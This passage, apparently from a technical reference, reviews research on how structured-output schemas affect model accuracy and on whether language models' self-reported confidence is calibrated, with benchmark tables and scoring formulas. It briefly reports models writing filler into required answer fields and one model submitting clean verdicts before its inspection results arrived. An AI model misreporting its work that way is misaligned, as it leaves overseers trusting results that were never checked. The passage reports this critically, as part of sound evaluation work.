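| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

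All six open models that Lee and colleagues tested lost accuracy on average, while the three newer closed models lost none when only asked for a format. The large drop for GPT-5.4 nano came from enforcing formats other than JSON. For the open models, asking for a format caused most of the loss. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it when the prompt only asked for the format, and 3 showed it only under enforcement.

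Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, got a very different result for one of the same models. Fan gave each of four models 100 hard mathematics problems and included a control that asked in prose for everything the JSON version asked for. The last column comes from separate runs in which the model solved the problem freely and then converted its solution to JSON.

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON | JSON after free reasoning |
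|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 56.7% |

Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's study and none in *The Format Tax*. Much of the difference probably comes from the schemas. The mathematics example in *The Format Tax* has two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required the known values, the approach, each step with a verification, and more. Haiku often reached its output limit before it finished. But GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when its output limit was four times as high and it finished every answer, so cut-off answers don't explain the whole loss.

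The full security report in this reference has more fields than Fan's schema, and Fan found that the accuracy penalty grows with the schema's complexity. A weak component could therefore lose a lot of accuracy when filling in a thorough report. Strong models lose less, although Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on very hard competition problems, a difference of 7 answers out of 133.

Enforcement can reduce accuracy more than Lee and colleagues' results suggest. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B but 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. The paper recommends comparing accuracy with and without enforcement on the model a company intends to use. This seems sensible, since the effect varied so much between the models tested.

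### Drafting first

The usual remedy, letting the component reason freely and fill in the fields afterwards, works well in these tests. Fan recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues added a second call that only reformatted the first answer, which significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format and made 2 worse. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before it answered improved 43 and made 11 worse. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, but a coordinator could use it only for weaker components and difficult questions.

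These benchmarks require only one answer, so little can be lost in reformatting. A report with several claims, conflicting evidence and open questions is closer to a summary, so turning the draft into the report is another handoff where information can be lost. For example, the security component might mention the mobile app in its draft but leave it out of the residuals. The system should store the draft with the report so that an investigator can tell whether the component missed the problem or omitted it when filling in the form.

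### Required fields and "unknown"

Models can also put filler in a required field. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. In some cases the model skipped the calculation and wrote "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. A model in *EAIR* failed in a similar way when it submitted clean verdicts before its inspection results arrived.

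Required fields can also prompt real work rather than filler. On the logic puzzles, OLMo 3.1 32B made a quick guess without reasoning in 16% of its free-form answers, and requiring a reasoning field stopped this. The effect seems to depend on the model and the format, so a coordinator should test for both real work and filler.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a result that helps to show what happens when a schema has no "unknown" option. Let $y^*$ be the right answer, $P(y^*)$ the probability that the model gives it without enforcement, and $Z_t$ the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted tokens at step $t$ on the way to that answer. With enforcement, the probability becomes

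$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(y^*)$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so enforcement can only help, by removing malformed alternatives and sharing their probability among the rest. In tests on eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that excluded impossible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters when the puzzle's solution has four.

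The proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same and that the schema permits the right answer. The first assumption may fail if software enforces the format from the first word and cuts the reasoning short. The second fails if the schema omits the right answer. Suppose the evidence doesn't justify any severity rating, and the security component gives "unknown" a probability of 0.60, "low" 0.25, "medium" 0.10 and "high" 0.05. If the schema omits "unknown", the other probabilities are divided by 0.40, and the component reports "low" with a probability of 0.625. This makes doubt look like a firm rating, much as confidence laundering does.

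Allowing "unknown" helps only if components use it at the right times. The mathematics, science and logic questions can't test this, because they all have answers. Rahman's validity field comes closer to testing it. GLM-5.2 declined to call its result valid in all 385 readable outputs on damaged evidence, and called it valid in all 85 on full evidence. This is encouraging if the prompts did not reveal whether the evidence was damaged, but it comes from one run of one model, and the damage was deliberate. A search under an outdated package name leaves no visible gap in the evidence, so a component could answer "low" or "none" without detecting a problem, even with "unknown" available.

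## Is self-reported confidence calibrated?

A component that misses a problem can still attach a high probability to its conclusion, as the faulty security report did with 0.97. One false claim doesn't show that the component's probabilities are unreliable, because even if they were accurate, about 3 in 100 claims at that level would be false. Researchers have compared stated probabilities with actual results for quiz answers, exam grading, software repairs and laboratory measurements. In some tests the probabilities were accurate to within a few percentage points, and in others they were more than 50 points too high.

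### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A component is *calibrated* if the claims to which it gives a certain probability turn out true that often. Let $c$ be the reported confidence, and let $Y$ be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines calibration as

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every probability $p$ that the component reports. Few claims share exactly the same probability, so researchers usually sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare averages. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

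$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \, |\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$, $\bar{c}_b$ their average confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ the share that are true. The result depends partly on how the researchers draw the bins. The *Brier score* avoids this by averaging the squared error of each claim:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures. The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, which means a component can't improve its expected score by reporting anything other than its actual estimate.

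*Discrimination* is the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. AUROC, which Shi and colleagues used to compare handoffs, measures this ability. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

Suppose three components each make 100 claims, of which 70 are true.

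| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every claim | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for every claim | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for 60 claims (54 true) and 0.4 for 40 claims (16 true) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

When the component reports 0.9 for every claim, each of the 70 true claims adds $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$ and each of the 30 false ones adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, for an average of 0.25. Reporting 0.7 for every claim gives perfect calibration, but a coordinator with time to check 40 claims would have to pick them at random. If it instead checks the 40 claims that the last component marked 0.4, it will find 24 of the 30 false ones.

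The Brier score separates these cases because it combines two things. If we group the claims that share a confidence $c_g$, and $a_g$ is the share of the group that is true, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} \left[ (c_g - a_g)^2 + a_g(1 - a_g) \right]$$

The squared gap penalises miscalibration. The term $a_g(1 - a_g)$ is largest when half the claims in a group are true, and zero when all are true or all are false. For the component that always reports 0.9, the squared gap is 0.04 and the second term is 0.21.

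### Short questions with known answers

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as early evidence that models can express calibrated confidence when asked in a suitable way. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that asking a model for a probability could give meaningful estimates without access to its internals. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high but tended to improve as models became more capable.

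To test newer models, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private to keep them out of training data. A quarter of the questions involve spatial reasoning, a quarter exact calculation, and a quarter the recall of a particular word from a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time returning a letter and a probability in JSON. A volunteer also answered them, with internet access and one minute per question.

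The best Brier score was 0.103 and the worst 0.367. The researchers compare these scores with a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who picks one of the four options at random and reports 25%:

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

A component can score worse than this baseline and still be well calibrated. One that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 is as well calibrated as the random guesser and far more accurate, but its score of 0.21 is worse because the guesser is wrong so predictably. A more informative comparison is $a(1 - a)$, the score a model would get by always reporting its own overall accuracy $a$. The last column of the table gives this figure.

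| Answers from | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always reporting own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

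The two best models have the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave more correct answers and Claude Opus 4.6 was better at indicating which of its answers were correct. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of five models that did worse than the random guesser, but its reported confidence was still useful information. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a coordinator would have done much better using the model's average accuracy instead of its reported confidence.

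Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, did worse than both models from the previous generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the highest. The last two differ by less than the variation between runs.

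The 200 questions were all written by one author and cover little ground. The four fixed options also make it unusually easy for a model to report that it is guessing, because 25% is an obvious number to give. Models reported about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but were right considerably more often, so some of the answers may have been easier to guess than intended.

Results can be even better when models write their own short answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 100 trivia questions and give a confidence for each answer. The researchers later dropped one question because its answer was disputed. DeepSeek had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956, and Sonnet had an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937. These figures are rough because DeepSeek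 got only nine questions wrong and Sonnet eight.

The results also depended on a check of the answer key. Meyer and colleagues inspected every answer the scoring program had marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. A correct answer given with 95% confidence looks like overconfidence if the key is wrong. The researchers describe no similar check of answers marked right, and any errors among those would make the models look better than they are.

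A component's report resembles a list of claims more than a single answer. In a smaller test of this format, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Its confidence averaged 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for claims that Wikipedia contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, so the gap is uncertain, but a coordinator that accepted every claim above 0.8 could easily have accepted false ones.

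### Better than the alternatives, but still weak

A coordinator could instead estimate a model's confidence without relying on what the model reports. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on a task closer to the work of a component. Seven open models decided whether students' science answers met a given item in a marking scheme. For *self-report*, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. For *self-consistency*, the model graded the same answer five times, and its confidence was the share of votes for the majority verdict. For *token probability*, the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" or "no" as it wrote its verdict.

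The table shows averages over three datasets for the four models with at least 70 billion parameters, which answered correctly about 75% of the time.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.142 | 0.202 | 0.629 |
| Self-consistency | 0.221 | 0.230 | 0.551 |
| Token probability | 0.242 | 0.244 | 0.640 |

Self-reported confidence had the lowest calibration error on every dataset, for both large and small models, and needed a fifth as many calls as self-consistency. For the three smaller models, its expected calibration error was 0.197. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues conclude that asking models for their confidence is a practical way to identify reliable grades.

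The paper's own numbers support a weaker conclusion. If each large model had always reported its average accuracy, the Brier score would have been at most 0.185, better than self-report's 0.202. A teacher would need to mark only a modest sample of answers by hand to estimate that accuracy. Self-report was also only somewhat better than chance at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.629. To keep errors among automatically accepted verdicts below 10%, a teacher could have accepted only 4% of all verdicts on one dataset, 17% on another and 31% on the third.

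Part of the problem is that the models' confidence scores were mostly high. Across self-report and token probability, 86% were above 0.8. A coordinator that used 0.8 as its threshold would accept almost everything, so it would need to base the threshold on the scores the component gives.

Repeated sampling can also overstate confidence, because the samples may all make the same mistake. In the grading study, all five votes agreed in 89.5% of cases, but the verdicts were wrong far more often than that level of agreement suggests. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Counts such as the security component's 12 out of 20 runs could mislead in the same way.

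### Why the results seem to disagree

Differences in task difficulty account for much of the disagreement. A component that always reports 0.9 confidence would look almost perfectly calibrated on trivia questions if it answered 91% of them correctly. The same component would be 15 points overconfident as a grader if it was right 75% of the time, and 55 points overconfident on software repairs if it completed 35% of them. A low calibration error on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a component can recognise when it is likely to fail.

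Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* tests models on 2,500 very hard questions, mostly written by professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Models give an answer and a confidence for each question. The leaderboard reports *root-mean-square calibration error*, the square root of the average squared gap across bins, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

In November 2026, the reported errors ranged from 20 to 89 percentage points. The table gives the two most accurate entries and some of the named models whose 1 May 2026 figures appear in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is roughly the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it reported 100% confidence on every question.

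| Entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error from always reporting 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate entry, November | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second most accurate, November | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, but on the exam it did little better than if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. Claude Opus 4.6, the other top model on ConfidenceBench, had a calibration error of 46 points on the exam in February 2026, according to an earlier copy of *Humanity's Last Exam*. It answered 34% of the exam's questions correctly, compared with 76% on the easier ConfidenceBench. Good calibration on ConfidenceBench did not carry over to the exam. Hard questions don't always lead to large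 calibration errors, though, since the second most accurate entry in November had the lowest error on the exam's leaderboard.

The exam's design probably exaggerates overconfidence. Scale Labs accepted exact-answer questions for human review only if several leading models got them wrong. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but on a test of only the 100 questions it missed, it would report 90% confidence and score zero. Later models weren't used to select the questions, but they may well share some of the same weaknesses.

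Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. *Humanity's Last Exam* describes an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. The exam's organisers partly replicated the finding and now maintain a regularly revised version of the exam.

Reported confidence also depends on how it is requested. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent ways, for example as the probability that the answer was wrong. Individual scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. When DeepSeek assessed its answer in a separate call, its ECE was 0.133, compared with 0.029 when it gave the confidence along with the answer. In an earlier test by Scale AI, a change of prompt cut the calibration error of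 OpenAI's o3 from 24% to 9% without affecting its accuracy, mostly by removing low scores. The same change did not affect the other models' calibration.

The grading study compares self-report with two other ways of estimating confidence, and self-report performs best. ConfidenceBench and the exam compare stated confidence with whether the answers were correct. Self-report can therefore be the best of the three methods and still be too inaccurate to act on.

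Difficulty and selection don't fully explain the differences, because discrimination also varied, with an AUROC of about 0.95 on trivia and 0.63 for the large graders. One possible reason is that a model often has some indication of whether it can recall a fact, while a grader that misunderstands a marking scheme may have no indication that its verdict is wrong. But the studies used different models, so comparing them can't test this explanation.

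### Predicting whether work will succeed

A component may report on work that takes hundreds of steps, any one of which can spoil the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence in this setting on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial software repairs. One agent changed the code, and tests determined whether the change worked. Another agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished change.

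| Model | Tasks completed | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and the estimates hardly distinguished good changes from bad ones. A coordinator that accepted every finished change with an estimate of at least 0.7 would have accepted 72% of the failures.

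Seeing the finished work did not improve the ranking and may have made it worse. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because it depended on an exact internal name that the agent might not know. After reading a plausible-looking change, the second agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed. The differences in AUROC between the two stages are too small to be statistically reliable with 100 tasks, although they are in the same direction for all three models.

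Claude Opus 4.5's estimates during the work became more accurate on average without becoming more informative about individual runs. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. The halfway average was 10 points above the true success rate, but confidence fell about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed. The AUROC was 0.52 at both the halfway and three-quarter points, so the estimates were almost no help to a coordinator deciding which runs to stop.

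These results may be worse than a coordinator would see in practice. The agents that made the estimates could read the code but not run it, so they lacked the test results that the security and test components in the library example would normally have. Kaddour and colleagues also found that asking the second agent to look for bugs before estimating reduced overconfidence, so the size of the gap depends partly on the instructions.

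Even so, other studies of agents and coding tasks found the same overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested overestimated how often it would succeed on 1,140 short Python tasks. Most models did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were not consistently less overconfident than weaker ones. The researchers switched off extended reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before making their prediction.

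*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured the confidence of a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, at each step of its work. Before any special training, the agent's ECE was 0.277 over the early steps and 0.419 over all steps, though its average confidence was about 0.48 in both cases. One likely reason is that longer runs fail more often, while the agent's reported confidence stayed about the same. Training reduced the ECE over all steps to 0.115.

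### Confidence ranges when an assumption is false

When a claim is a measurement, a component can express its confidence as a range. 95% ranges are calibrated if they contain the true value 95% of the time. The share of ranges that contain the true value is called *coverage*. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested the ranges that AI agents reported after running simulated experiments. Each agent received a simulated plate of unknown material, the results of one heating experiment, and a program that predicts how heat flows through such a plate. The agent could design up to four more experiments. It then had to report how well the material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air, each with a 95% range.

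In some tasks, the supplied program was missing some of the physics. For example, the plate might contain a glued joint that the program did not model. The program's predictions could still match the measurements closely, but with the wrong values for the material.

Coverage alone would reward an agent for reporting absurdly wide ranges. Weston and colleagues therefore also used a proper scoring rule for ranges. For a range from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, all on a logarithmic scale, the score is

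$$\text{IS} = (u - l) + 40\,(l - y)_+ + 40\,(y - u)_+$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The agent pays for the width of its range, plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a confident miss of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. Lower is better.

When the program had no flaws, all nine models did well, with a median score of 0.010 or lower. The table shows coverage when the program was missing physics, at each model's default reasoning setting and at whichever higher setting scored best.

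| Model | Coverage at default | Coverage with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% |

Fable and Astra succeeded without being more cautious. Astra's ranges were about as wide as those of Opus or narrower, but its typical error was 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus. In one practice task, the material conducted heat better as it warmed up, which the program did not allow for. Opus heated the sample strongly in every experiment and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75, when the true value was 0.70. Astra added gentler experiments, in which the effect was too small to matter, and reported 0.70,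 with a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

Opus recovered at a higher reasoning setting, but wrote about 47,000 tokens per task instead of 3,500. Long reasoning alone was not enough, since Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default and still had 38% coverage. Advice to widen the ranges made no difference to the three Claude 5.5 models that received it.

The same report could also contain one calibrated claim and one that was badly miscalibrated. Besides the three properties, each agent had to predict the result of an experiment that it could not run. For Astra and the current Claude models, the result fell within the stated range every time, even when the program was missing physics and their ranges for the material's properties were wrong. A coordinator that tested only the predictions would have wrongly concluded that the whole report was reliable. This is a strong reason to attach confidence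 to individual claims and to check calibration separately for each kind of claim.

The tasks come from a single area of physics, and Weston and colleagues deliberately made the program misleading in many of them, so the 62% coverage for Opus doesn't estimate how often its ranges hold in ordinary laboratory work. The result does show how a number can be reasonable under a wrong assumption. The security component's 0.97 has the same weakness because it rested on the old package name.

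### Where the answer is yes, no or unknown

For the models and tasks tested so far, the evidence supports these answers.

| Models and task | Calibrated? | Can the confidence rank claims? |
|---|---|---|
| The best general models on short questions of ordinary difficulty | Yes, roughly, with an ECE of 0.03 to 0.09 | Yes |
| Weaker models on the same kind of question | Often no, with an ECE as high as 0.34 | Varies by model |
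| Open models grading students' answers | No | Slightly better than chance |
| Leading models on questions that earlier models failed | No, with errors of at least 20 points | Unknown, because the leaderboard doesn't report it |
| Coding agents from late 2025 on large software repairs | No, with estimates 34 to 55 points too high | Barely |
| Current models measuring a material with a sound program | Yes, on one kind of experiment | Not tested |
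| The same task with missing physics | Yes for Astra and Fable, yes for Opus 5.5 with much more reasoning, and no for the others at their default settings | Not tested |
| Current models on large software repairs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Separate claims in a long report on finished work | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row matters most for structured reports, and the closest evidence for it is the set of 100 biographical claims. None of these studies tested claims like the one the security component gave a confidence of 0.6, so the coordinator has no good basis for treating that number as a 60% chance.

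The company could check whether a component's confidence is calibrated by recording its claims, the confidence reported for each, and whether each turned out to be true. Collecting enough claims takes time. If 70 of 100 claims reported at 0.9 turn out to be true, the margin of error is about 9 points, which is small enough to show that the component is overconfident. If 7 of 10 are true, the margin is nearly 30 points, and the component might still be calibrated. The company also has to start a new record when the supplier replaces the model or the company changes the prompt, since either change can alter the component's calibration.

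## Can reported confidence be corrected?

A company that finds a component overconfident can train it to report more accurate confidence levels, or adjust the reported levels afterwards. Training can help only if the model has some internal indication of which claims are likely to be wrong. Studies of how models produce confidence levels suggest that models often have such an indication.

### Where the number comes from

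A model might work out its confidence only when a prompt asks for it, or it might form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the second possibility, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model trivia questions with its own answers and asked for its confidence. They copied the hidden state at the line break after the answer from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

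They also stopped the model from reading the question or the answer at the point where it writes its rating. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed about 21%. The assessment also reflects more than the probabilities of the words in the answer, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%.

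An early assessment can still be wrong, and the model's stated confidence may not follow its best internal signal of correctness. Miao and Ungar (2026) studied this in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the model's hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual share, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

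A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Stated confidence could therefore change with little change in the correctness signal. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that stated confidence is more closely related to whether the model will stand by an answer or abstain than to whether the answer is correct.

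Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for confidence and accuracy opposed each other when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but the cause is uncertain because their prompt asked for the rating first and they read the hidden states before the model had written any reasoning. Asking for the rating separately isn't a safe general fix, since it made DeepSeek's calibration worse in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues.

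Researchers can also adjust the hidden states directly. Miao and Ungar used the first probe's estimate to steer the stated confidence. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two smaller models to a small set of internal parts, and altered ten of those parts in each model.

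For Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest result reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A gentler adjustment had a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. The answers were the same both times, so the first adjustment must have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. All these adjustments require access to the model's internals, and the probe also needs training questions with known answers.

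### A reward for an honest number

Training can change how a model converts its internal signal into a number. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training reduced the gap between Llama-3-8B's average confidence and its accuracy from 52 points to about 5, mainly by changing this conversion.

The usual training of reasoning models does not encourage accurate confidence. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer scores 1 whether the model reports a confidence of 0.6 or 0.97. Answering "unknown" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score.

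Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. Let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the reported confidence:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Suppose the security component's claim has a 60% chance of being true.

| Reported confidence | Reward if true | Reward if false | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.999 | −0.941 | 0.223 |
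| 0.60 | 0.840 | −0.360 | 0.360 |

To see why the honest report wins, let $p$ be the true chance of success. The expected Brier penalty is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Subtracting it from the expected correctness reward, $p$, gives

$$E[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the reward is highest when $q = p$. The reward is then $p^2$, which grows with the chance of being right, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

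Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer certain to be wrong, report zero confidence and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues also show that some proper scoring rules don't work in this formula. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

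Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA examples, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer the question. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | ECE, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
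| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with very little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. That analysis reduced the conventionally trained model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

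The gain in useful information was smaller. The trained model had a Brier score of 0.21 on HotpotQA, where lower is better, compared with 0.235 for always reporting the average accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, an average error of 21 points is still large enough to put many claims on the wrong side of a threshold.

### Training without examples of doubt

The Brier penalty can teach a model to report low confidence only if the model sometimes does so during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open models reported confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. Even when they were wrong, the models mostly reported one of a few high values.

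Reinforcement learning learns from the outputs it samples, so it has little effect on a value that the model rarely reports. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model reports confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value, $J$ the average expected reward, and $\eta_i$ the internal score that training adjusts. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i (u_i - J)$$

Suppose the right confidence is 0.6, but the model reports 0.95 in 98% of cases and 0.6 in the other 2%. The pressure to report 0.6 more often is 0.0024. If the model reported the two values equally often, the pressure would be 0.031, about 13 times as strong.

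Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that its ability to rank answers didn't improve during training, although AUROC, which measures that ability, rose from 0.72 to 0.82 across their mathematics tests. The clustering of its confidence scores therefore slowed the improvement but didn't prevent it.

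One remedy, *CalibSFT*, first trains the model on examples that use the whole confidence scale. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is halfway between the share of correct answers and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the average target is 0.6, the same as the share of correct answers. Training uses equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns only the confidence, not the reasoning, from wrong answers.

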